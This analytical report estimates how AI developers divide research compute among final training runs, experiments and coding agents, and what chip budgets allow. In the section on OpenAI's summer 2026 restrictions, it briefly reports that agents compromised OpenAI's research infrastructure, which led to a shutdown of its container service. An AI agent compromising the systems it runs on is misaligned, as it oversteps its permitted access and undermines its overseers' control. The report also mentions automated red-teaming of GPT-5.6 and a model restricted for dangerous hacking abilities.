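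To handle this uncertainty, Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws behind Epoch AI's chip counts. In each of 50,000 rounds, they randomly drew an MFU, a price and, where a company had published too little about a model, a FLOP count. They used the same MFU and price for every model in a round because they think these depend mostly on the market and the period. This makes the final range wider, because if each model had its own random MFU, overestimates for some models would partly cancel underestimates for others.

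A company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting one quarter later.

| Company | Research compute | Spending period | Models released | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | 22.6% |
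| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share is largely due to a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train (90% interval $5 million to $51 million), about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. They think the estimate is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to those of the other two companies.

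But 12.2% understates final training's share for MiniMax's other models, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, because it excludes Hailuo's final training but includes the experiments behind it. If a third of MiniMax's research compute went to video, matching video's share of revenue, final training's share for the other models would be about 18%. The uncertainty about Hailuo 02's training cost matters even more. MiniMax's other models cost about $17 million to train, so final training's share for the whole company would be 16% if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million and almost half if it cost $51 million.

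The estimated share of Z.ai's compute spending that went to final training runs is probably too high. The company's disclosed total covers only what it paid outside suppliers for computing and omits the cost of equipment it owns and leases.

All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. If a dollar spent on final runs bought twice as many FLOP as a dollar spent on other research, OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of spending, would account for about 18% of the arithmetic. If it bought four times as many, which is roughly the efficiency gap between a well-run long job and very small experiments, the share would be 30%.

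### Measured costs of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published a breakdown that needs far fewer assumptions. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the GPU-hours that went into OLMo 3, a family of openly released language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each size comes in one version that answers directly and another that reasons at length first.

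The institute used 8.34 million H100-hours, of which 1.49 million went to final training runs. The other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to development, including failed runs, trials of different data mixtures and searches for good training settings. At $2 per H100-hour, the whole project would have cost about $17 million, including $3 million for the final runs.

These totals leave out the 4.9 million GPU-hours the institute used to generate synthetic training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips. Each of those hours took only about a third as much energy as an H100-hour. With data generation included, final runs used about 16% of the total energy.

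Development's share of the hours varied between stages of training. It was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final runs were long. In mid-training, a shorter stage on carefully selected data, it was 97.5%, because the researchers tried many data mixtures and the final run was short. In reinforcement learning it was 91 to 93%. A developer that adds more stages after pretraining will therefore tend to use a larger share of its compute for development, even if each new stage uses little compute.

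Morrison and colleagues think development's share of compute has risen because training now has more stages that need their own experiments. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covered the Allen Institute for AI's earlier models, which had up to 13 billion weights. That project was mostly pretraining, and development took about half of the compute. OLMo 3, a later model, had at least six stages that each required experiments. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two projects to compare, both at the same institute.

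The 82.2% from the OLMo records fits with Denain and Wu's results, which imply that 77 to 90% of research compute goes to something other than final runs. Some of this agreement is luck, because the OLMo records cover a single family of models, while a company's research budget also covers projects unrelated to its next release. The gap between development and final training would probably be smaller if measured in FLOP instead of hours, because experiments do less arithmetic per hour, though Morrison and colleagues suggest it would be larger.

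### Coding agents and other internal uses

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used about 700,000 A100-equivalent hours on automated attempts to get past the model's safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this equals about 220,000 H100-hours. At the late-November rent, those hours would cost around $700,000, a tiny part of a research budget of several billion dollars.

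OpenAI said in the same announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models that write and run code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. It did not give the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. At OpenAI's 2025 level of research spending, a 1% share would cost $83 million a year and would hardly affect the number of experiments the company could run. A 50% share would cost more than $4 billion a year, and coding agents would use as many chips as all other research combined.

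Because a share can't exceed 100%, the growth rate implies that internal coding inference used at most 1% of research compute at the start of 2026.

OpenAI also reported that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period. If both figures covered the same work, compute per token must have risen at least 4.5-fold, perhaps because staff switched to larger models or gave agents longer tasks. But the figures may cover different staff, since OpenAI's sales and finance teams use agents too.

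No other public source provides the missing figure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on what AI developers spend on each part of research. For inference, they wrote "No data available" and asked the companies to publish it. They assumed that spending on inference was still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments, which was probably true at the beginning of the year but may not be now. OpenAI has published figures on agent use per researcher, but in dollars at the prices customers pay. Converting these into a share of its chips would require knowing its profit margin.

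### Research and customers want the same chips

A developer that can't get as many chips as it wants has to choose between research and customers. In 2026, OpenAI said that it was short of compute and that demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's revenue and computing capacity both grew roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't prove that more chips bring in more revenue, because revenue also pays for chips. But if customers are waiting for capacity, moving a chip from research to inference should increase sales.

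A rough calculation suggests that an experiment can cost a developer more in lost sales than in rent. OpenAI ended 2025 with revenue of more than $20 billion a year and about 1.74 million H100e. If half of that capacity served users, and half of those users were paying, each H100e-hour spent on paying customers brought in about $5. An experiment that occupied 10,000 H100e for a week would then cost OpenAI more than $8 million in lost sales, compared with $3.4 million in rent at $2 per H100e-hour. The lost-sales figure is probably an overestimate, because any extra customers served with that compute would likely pay less than the average one.

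OpenAI could also take the chips from its free users, whose inference cost about $4 billion in 2025. But that would hurt its business too, since Sevilla and colleagues describe the free service as OpenAI's main form of advertising, and the company has begun to show ads to some of its users.

OpenAI's total compute spending rose by about $9.5 billion between 2024 and 2025. Most of the increase went to serving customers, but research got roughly a third, so customer demand has not so far reduced OpenAI's research compute in absolute terms.

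Anthropic's spending in 2026 also gives some idea of what research time is worth to a developer. The company paid $5 billion for expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, when it could instead have moved some of its research chips to serving customers. If it needed the extra capacity mainly for customers, it must have thought the research on those chips was worth more than the rent.

Developers can move chips between projects within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a new model called Astra because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell 59% the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose 17%. The other models had started with far more GPUs, so their increase offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests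 that researchers had plenty of other experiments ready to run. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the remaining chips went to customers, went to other research or sat idle.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work. A company a year behind can read papers, hear rumours, study how the leading models behave and train on text those models generated. Knowing that something is possible also saves some experiments. If followers could skip all of OpenAI's exploration and repeat only the final runs, they would need about a tenth of its research compute. But they still have to get a training method to work on their own chips and data, so the saving must be smaller.

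If the theory is right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has also said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which is independent evidence that MiniMax learned from a leading model. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's and probably overstated. The evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude is also much weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that one of Z.ai's models often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

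Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies seem too few to settle the matter. The whole difference between MiniMax and Z.ai could come from the estimated cost of one video model. The companies also have different products, and a company that releases nearly everything it trains will show a higher share for final training than one that keeps many models to itself, regardless of how much either has learned from others. OLMo 3 is inconclusive too. Only 18% of its GPU-hours went to final runs, even though its developers could draw on years of published research, but they also run some experiments in order to publish the results.

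The share of compute used for experiments may not be the right thing to measure. A follower that needs half as many experiments and trains models half as large will have the same share as the leader, despite spending much less. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute. A fair test would compare what companies spent on experiments to reach the same level of capability.

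More data may come from American companies. Denain and Wu hoped in March 2026 that stock offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide it. Anthropic's filings are now public, including its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 17 November 2026. Repeating the calculation for Anthropic would also require an estimate of the FLOP behind each Claude model. Several years of figures from one company would be more useful, because they could show whether the share spent on final runs falls as it catches up with the leaders.

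## How many experiments and AI agents a compute budget can run at once: calculations

A developer that spends a tenth of its research compute on final training runs has the other nine tenths for everything else. How many experiments fit into that depends mostly on how many chips each one needs:

experiments at once = accelerators × research share × share left after final runs × usable share ÷ accelerators per experiment

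OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for research. Setting aside a tenth of that half for final training runs leaves 765,000 H100e, enough to run 765 experiments at once on 1,000 H100e each. If only 85% of the chips are assigned to a job at any moment, as in Meta's busier research cluster, the number drops to 650.

The number finished in a year depends on how long each one takes:

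experiments a year = experiments at once × 365 ÷ days per experiment

At a goodput of 90%, a test that needs seven productive days takes 7.8 days. The 650 slots would then complete about 30,500 tests a year, compared with 39,900 if nothing were lost. The table applies the same losses to other sizes. Its last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and an MFU of 25%.

| Chips per experiment | At once, before losses | Finished in a year, after losses | FLOP in one productive week |
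|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95,600 | 3.8 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 7,650 | 305,000 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 765 | 30,500 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 76 | 3,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, in a week, eight chips could train a model with 3 billion weights, and 1,000 chips could train one with 35 billion.

A developer would not run 3.8 million small tests. Epoch AI guesses that all the frontier labs together employ around 10,000 people, so each person would have to design and interpret 380 tests a year. The figure of 765 experiments of 1,000 chips is also an upper limit, because the same chips generate training data and run agents. Dean's best guess for 2025 is that research experiments take only 5% of a leading developer's compute, synthetic data 20% and training runs 40%. On that split, 1.7 million H100e would support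 85 experiments of 1,000 chips. Some of Dean's "training runs" are probably large trials that other people would count as experiments, so the true number is likely between 85 and 765.

### How many GPT-4s fit into a million H100s

Epoch AI writes that a lab with a million H100e could do "dozens" of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's training run. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial summary, it took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on roughly 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at an MFU of 32 to 36%.

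At an MFU of 25%, the same run would need 24 million H100-hours. Finishing it in 95 days would take 10,600 chips, so a million H100s could support 94 such runs at once. Finishing in 30 days would take 33,500 chips per run, so the same million could support only 30.

| MFU | Runs at once, 30 days each | Runs at once, 95 days each |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 | 57 |
| 25% | 30 | 94 |
| 35% | 42 | 132 |

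"Dozens" is therefore about right for runs of one to three months. At an MFU of 25%, a million H100s complete about 360 GPT-4-scale runs a year, or about one a day, regardless of how long each run takes.

Published estimates for single sites tend to be higher. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4's training took. At an MFU of 25%, 70 simultaneous runs would need about 740,000 H100s, nearly as many as the largest known site had half a year later, so Lee probably assumed more efficient training. *GPT-4 Tokens* also gives a time of 55 days on 8,192 H100s for GPT-4's training, which works out to an MFU of 56% in 16-bit arithmetic, well above that in any of the operating logs.

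GPT-4 finished training in 2022, and later models needed far more computing power. The geometric mean of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is 63,000 H100s. If training took that many, a million H100s could support about 16 such runs at once, and OpenAI's 765,000 could support about 12.

### How many agents one chip can serve

Agents need a different calculation, because they mostly generate text:

agents at once = tokens per second from all the chips ÷ tokens per second per agent

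How fast a group of chips can generate tokens depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. The chips read the model's weights once to generate the next token for all the agents they are running. But they must also read each agent's KV cache, the stored record of its session so far. No other agent can use that cache, and it grows with every file the agent opens.

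Long sessions therefore use up bandwidth quickly. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the total was 20 billion tokens a second. It fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per agent, roughly the slowest speed that users accept, one chip could serve about 170 agents with 8,000 tokens of input each, 50 with 25,000 or four with 128,000.

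Dean used the same reasoning to forecast how many AI researchers a leading developer could run in 2027. Dean imagined a large inference processor with 17.8 terabytes of memory that could be read at 720 terabytes a second. It would run a model with 10 trillion weights, which fill 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Dean reserved 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 terabytes for the agents' records, enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of context each. Every step reads the weights and records, 16 terabytes in total, so each agent gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these processors could run 440,000 agents.

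The developer can also run fewer, faster agents. Dean's other extreme spreads each copy of the model over ten processors and has it serve only ten agents. Together, the ten processors read 7,200 terabytes a second. Each step reads 5.3 terabytes and produces one token per agent, so each agent gets about 1,350 tokens a second. The thousand processors then run 1,000 agents, 1/440 as many as at the first extreme. Each is 30 times as fast, so total output is about one-fifteenth as large. For early 2027, Dean chose a compromise of 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second, using 6% of the developer's compute.

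### The same method with 2026 models

Two of Dean's inputs now look too pessimistic. Dean assumes that each agent's records take 25 gigabytes, or 1.25 megabytes per token of context, but Kimi K2.6 compresses its records to about 35 kilobytes per token. The models are also smaller than the 10 trillion weights Dean assumes. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights.

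This calculation assumes a model of Kimi K3's size with Kimi K2.6's records, running on a rack of 72 GB300s. The model's weights fill 1.4 terabytes. In practice the rack reads about 173 terabytes a second, 30% of its peak. An agent writing 30 tokens a second must produce one every 33 milliseconds, and the rack can read 5.8 terabytes in that time. Reading the weights uses 1.4 terabytes of that, which leaves 4.4 terabytes for the agents' records.

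- With 27,000 tokens of context, a record takes 0.95 gigabytes. The rack can serve about 4,600 agents, or 64 per chip.
- With 100,000 tokens, a record takes 3.5 gigabytes, and the rack can serve about 1,250 agents, or 17 per chip. Its memory has room for 5,500 such records, so bandwidth runs out well before space does.
- With 100,000 tokens and twice the speed, only 6 agents fit on each chip.

A benchmark gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until they become too slow. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 at 30 tokens a second, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The agreement with 64 is partly luck, because DeepSeek's model is smaller and the benchmark allows speculative decoding, in which a small model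 drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once. The agents also pause while their tools run, for a median of about a second according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

A megawatt of accelerator power can run more agents if each one runs more slowly. Nvidia's estimate is 61,400 agents at 30 tokens a second each, and Forkast's is 91,507 at 20. Both come to about 1.8 million tokens a second, so running more agents at the slower speed barely changes the total output.

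The older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and DeepSeek's weights, at half a byte each, take up 0.8 terabytes of it. Software may also explain some of the gap, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up while Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up itself.

Memory space can also become the limit when sessions are very long. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, half of the requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro had more than 88,000 tokens of input. Eight B300s kept about 43 million tokens of context in fast memory, and eight B200s kept 22 million. The B300s held nearly twice as much context with only 50% more memory because the model's weights take up 0.8 terabytes on either set, which leaves roughly 1.5 terabytes free on the B300s and 0.7 on the B200s. An agent that is waiting for a program to finish uses no bandwidth, but its context still takes up space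 in fast memory unless the software moves it to slower memory.

The number of agents a whole fleet can run depends heavily on the type of chip. If a developer with 1.7 million H100e gave Dean's 6% to research agents, the agents would have 102,000 H100e. That would run about 2.3 million agents at 30 tokens a second on GB300s, but only 143,000 on H200s.

### Published counts of digital workers

Estimates of how many "digital workers" a developer could run differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because people disagree about how much computing replaces one person. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI processed about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, and it converted this total into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million people. The second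 used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which was 100,000 to 1 million. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million people, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

An older method is to divide a developer's computing power by that of a human brain. If the developer has 10²⁵ FLOP a day and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the result is only about 100,000 workers. The software tasks seem a better basis because they measure how much computation a model needs to do a job, while nobody knows how many FLOP a brain performs.

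| Estimate | Computing power | Workers or agents | Assumption about each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference, 480,000 H100e | 7 million | about 2.7 million tokens per workday |
| Brain comparison | the same | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| 01.me, March 2026 | the whole world | 6.8 million | 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week |
| Dean, for early 2027 | 400,000 H100e | 300,000 | 230 tokens a second |
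| GB300 benchmark | 102,000 H100e | 2.3 million | 30 tokens a second |

The world total in 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) is slightly lower than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. Both assume nearly the same amount of work per person, since 100 tokens a second for eight hours is 2.9 million tokens. In estimating supply, 01.me counts only the tokens a model writes and keeps half of the capacity free for busy periods. Epoch AI's total doesn't separate writing from reading, which takes much less compute per token.

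A count of agents means little without their speed and the model they run. Dean's 300,000 agents, running day and night, would generate about 6 trillion tokens a day, or 2.2 million workdays by Epoch AI's measure. The 2.3 million slower agents on GB300s would produce about the same if they never paused.

Besides the computing power to run them, these agents would need chips for experiments to do a researcher's whole job. After giving 102,000 H100e to agents, the developer would have 663,000 left, or about 0.3 for each of the 2.3 million agents. If every agent needed to run one week-long test on 1,000 chips, completing all the tests would take 67 years. That is why Dean keeps the agents' share at 6% throughout 2027 while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

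### What a tenfold budget changes

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and wants to run 100 independent tests, each of which takes 1,000 chips for a week. It can run ten at a time, so the work takes ten weeks. With 100,000 chips, it could run all 100 at once and finish in one week.

Now suppose the developer has ten tests, and each result determines what to try next. The tests have to run one at a time, so they take ten weeks whether the developer has 10,000 chips or 100,000. With 10,000, nine tenths of the chips are idle.

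Extra chips can speed up the chain in two ways, though neither makes it ten times as fast. First, the developer can put more chips on each test. If one of the seven days goes to setting up and checking results, and ten times as many chips speed up the other six days eightfold, a test takes 1.75 days and the chain takes 17.5 days, which is four times as fast as before.

The developer can also run follow-up tests before it knows which ones it will need. If each test has two possible outcomes, it can run a test, both possible follow-ups and all four tests that might come after those at once. These seven tests complete three steps of the chain in a week, so ten steps take four weeks. Each further step the developer looks ahead roughly doubles the number of tests, to 15 and then 31. Researchers also need to know in advance what the follow-ups would be, and they often don't.

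### Limits on speeding up one run

A training run processes text in batches, one per step, and the steps must happen in order. If a run uses 10 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million, it has 500,000 steps. If each step takes at least one second, the run lasts at least 5.8 days, no matter how many chips it uses. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging a batch adds little to what the model learns from it.

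Using more chips also means exchanging more data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) models the ways of dividing a run among chips, all of which require moving data within and between chips. Once moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, adding chips mostly increases the time spent waiting for data, and MFU falls.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls the first of these limits serial depth, meaning that more compute allows more streams of experiments, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream. Trying every possibility at once would not avoid this limit, because a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each weight could take only two values.

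*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers thought that computing power and the time experiments take would probably hold back progress despite 900 times as much thinking. They also thought the copies could learn much more from the same compute, for example by designing better experiments. Five interviews about a hypothetical case are weak evidence, but the calculations in this section also suggest that these limits would matter.

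### Duplicated ideas

Many agents may also repeat one another's work. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover about 63 on average. A thousand agents would cover nearly all 100, so ten times as many agents test only 1.6 times as many ideas. Copies of one model probably cover fewer ideas than random choice would, because they tend to favour the same ones. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current models and writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

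Unlike people, agents can start with identical knowledge and read one another's logs immediately. A shared list of ideas already taken would prevent most of the overlap in the example, as long as there are enough ideas for every agent. If only 100 ideas are worth testing, the other 900 agents need new ones. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

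### Many small tests or a few large ones

The compute used by one test on 10,000 chips is enough for 1,250 equally long tests on eight chips each. A developer can therefore repeat small tests, which helps because two runs of the same recipe rarely give exactly the same score. To detect an improvement half as large as the typical random variation between runs, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each version. If each run lasts a week, the 64 runs needed to compare two versions use 512 chip-weeks on eight chips each. On 10,000 chips each, they would use 640,000 chip-weeks, nearly a week of OpenAI's entire experimental compute.

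Results from small experiments may not hold at scale, because some changes help only small models and others help only large ones. A training run of GPT-4.5's size takes about 1.1 million chip-weeks, 1,100 times as much as a week on 1,000 chips and 138,000 times as much as a week on eight.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would improve a large model. A one-week test on eight chips passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. A second week-long test, on 100 chips, passes 90% of the remaining good ideas and 20% of the remaining bad ones. A final week-long test, on 1,000 chips, passes every good idea and rejects every bad one. These rates are invented, and the costs assume the late-November price of $3.08 an hour to rent an H100.

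| Plan | Chip-weeks | Cost | Good ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, then 100, then 1,000 | 105,000 | $54 million | 36 |
| 8 chips, then 1,000 | 238,000 | $123 million | 40 |
| 1,000 chips for every idea | 1,000,000 | $517 million | 50 |

Screening in three stages uses by far the least computing power, but it takes three weeks because each stage must wait for the one before. A developer with 765,000 chips could test every idea on 1,000 chips in two weeks and would find 14 more good ideas. A developer short of chips should screen ideas on small models first, while one short of time may prefer to skip a stage.

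The answer also depends on which mistakes the small test makes. If it passed half of the bad ideas instead of a fifth, later tests could remove the extra ones, so the three-stage plan would still find 36 good ideas but use about 80% more compute. If it passed only a fifth of the good ideas, because most of them helped only large models, the plan would find just nine, since later tests can't recover ideas the developer has already dropped.

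Scaling experiments, which test one idea at several sizes, reduce this risk but save little on the largest run. A series on 8, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips for a week each takes about 11,100 chip-weeks, 90% of them in the last run. OpenAI's experimental compute could support at most 68 such series at a time, so researchers have to choose which ideas to test this way.

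## What laboratory records, surveys and trials show about research output

Chip counts and benchmarks give an upper limit on how many experiments and agents a developer can run. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers use agents. These figures suggest that an agent doing real research needs far more computing power than the benchmarks imply.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

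An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June the ratio was below one. The company counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Since 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours, each researcher at work had about one agent running round the clock, on average. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the total adds together the time of agents working in parallel and that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in results. People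 also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers for access through its programming interface (API). OpenAI's own cost is lower, because API prices include a profit margin. At $3.08 an hour each, $600 would rent about eight H100s for a day. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, enough to rent 95. For comparison, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

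These figures give a rough minimum for what an agent costs to run at API prices. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each and the next 40% at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 24.8 agent-hours gives about $38 per agent-hour. In the GB300 benchmark, one chip served 57.5 coding agents, so each agent used about 19 cents of chip time an hour at the late-November rent. Even if the computing cost OpenAI only a tenth of the API price, each agent would use a third of a B300, about 20 times as much as in the benchmark.

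OpenAI's researchers probably use larger models, longer contexts and faster settings than those in the benchmark. The two OpenAI figures may also cover slightly different sets of agents. Still, the gap is so large that benchmark-based counts, such as 2.3 million agents on 6% of a developer's chips, are probably much too high for research work.

Agents may still use only a modest part of OpenAI's research compute, even though their share grew 100-fold in six months. If the company has 3,000 researchers who use an average of $2,000 of inference a day, the total would be $2.2 billion a year at API prices. That is less than a tenth of research compute spending if research gets half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The number of researchers and their average use are both guesses, and a few very heavy users could raise the average a lot.

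### More experiments, but also more chips

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers adopted coding agents over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If the number of chips for experiments triples while the number of experimenters grows by half, each person has twice as many chips and can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents. OpenAI has not published how much the number of experiments increased, so outsiders cannot compare that increase with the increase in chips.

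The count also leaves out the size and value of each experiment. Researchers could double the count by running tests half as large. Agents make it easy to launch many runs, including ones a person would have rejected as pointless. A better measure would be the number of experiments of a given size per million accelerator-hours, and the share that led to a change in a released model.

Agents could still get more research out of the same chips. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by type of work. In January, the researchers mostly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. If an agent detects at night that a run has gone wrong and restarts it, the chips do useful work instead of sitting idle until morning.

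Some indirect evidence suggests that agents help in this way. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel that the questions moved to. Several teams had fewer visitors at the sessions where they helped others fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People may be getting answers faster, which would shorten the wait between experiments. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did in August, so people continued to choose nearly all the experiments.

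### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide a natural experiment, an unplanned change that lets outsiders see how people respond. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that ran programs in isolated environments for training. It then restored the service with many more restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions that applied only to Astra.

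The following week, the number of GPUs used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in GPUs for other models offset about 85% of that decline. The other models must therefore have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra (0.592 × 0.85 ÷ 0.172), and total use fell only about 2%.

The different results in July and August make sense because the July restrictions affected software that many projects shared, so teams could not simply switch to another model. In August they could, and the switch took no more than a week. Researchers can move chips to other work when they have that work ready and the software to run it.

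The August figures may overstate that flexibility. Other projects were still recovering from the July shutdown, so some of the 17.2% might have come even without restrictions on Astra. OpenAI also says that most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, and some of those tests may have been due to end anyway. There was no comparable group of projects that the restrictions did not affect.

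Research can lose value even when the chips stay in use. Researchers presumably run their most promising experiments first, so the replacements were probably worth less than the Astra work they displaced. If they were worth half as much per GPU, OpenAI would have lost more than half of the value of the displaced work while total GPU use barely changed. If a particular model is restricted to slow development, the developer will quickly put the freed chips to other uses. OpenAI makes the same point and argues that discussions about pacing AI should consider where the freed compute goes.

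### What researchers say about their own productivity

Developers have published more about how much AI helps researchers than about how much researchers would lose with fewer chips or colleagues. METR cites two surveys in which technical staff estimated their own gains from AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, gives an average of about fourfold, and a METR survey gives about twofold. Both sources recommend treating these estimates with great caution.

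People who use a tool every day may like it for reasons that have little to do with speed, and employees of an AI company have a stake in its success. Researchers can easily notice when an agent writes a program in ten minutes but may forget the hour they later spent finding its mistakes. METR also cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it.

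In the Anthropic survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few respondents, one changed answer would move that share by almost six percentage points.

Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled an individual researcher's productivity. A simple version of such a calculation assumes that research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles research output. But agents may write longer programs for the same job, and the gain is smaller if the extra code is worth less.

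A large gain on part of the job can also have a much smaller effect on the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster, a day's work still takes 0.55 days, so the researcher becomes about 1.8 times as productive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR trial of some of the work other than coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

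METR has also tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic directly. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. As at OpenAI, more chips are an obvious alternative explanation, since Anthropic's compute bill grew about fourfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet help researchers enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

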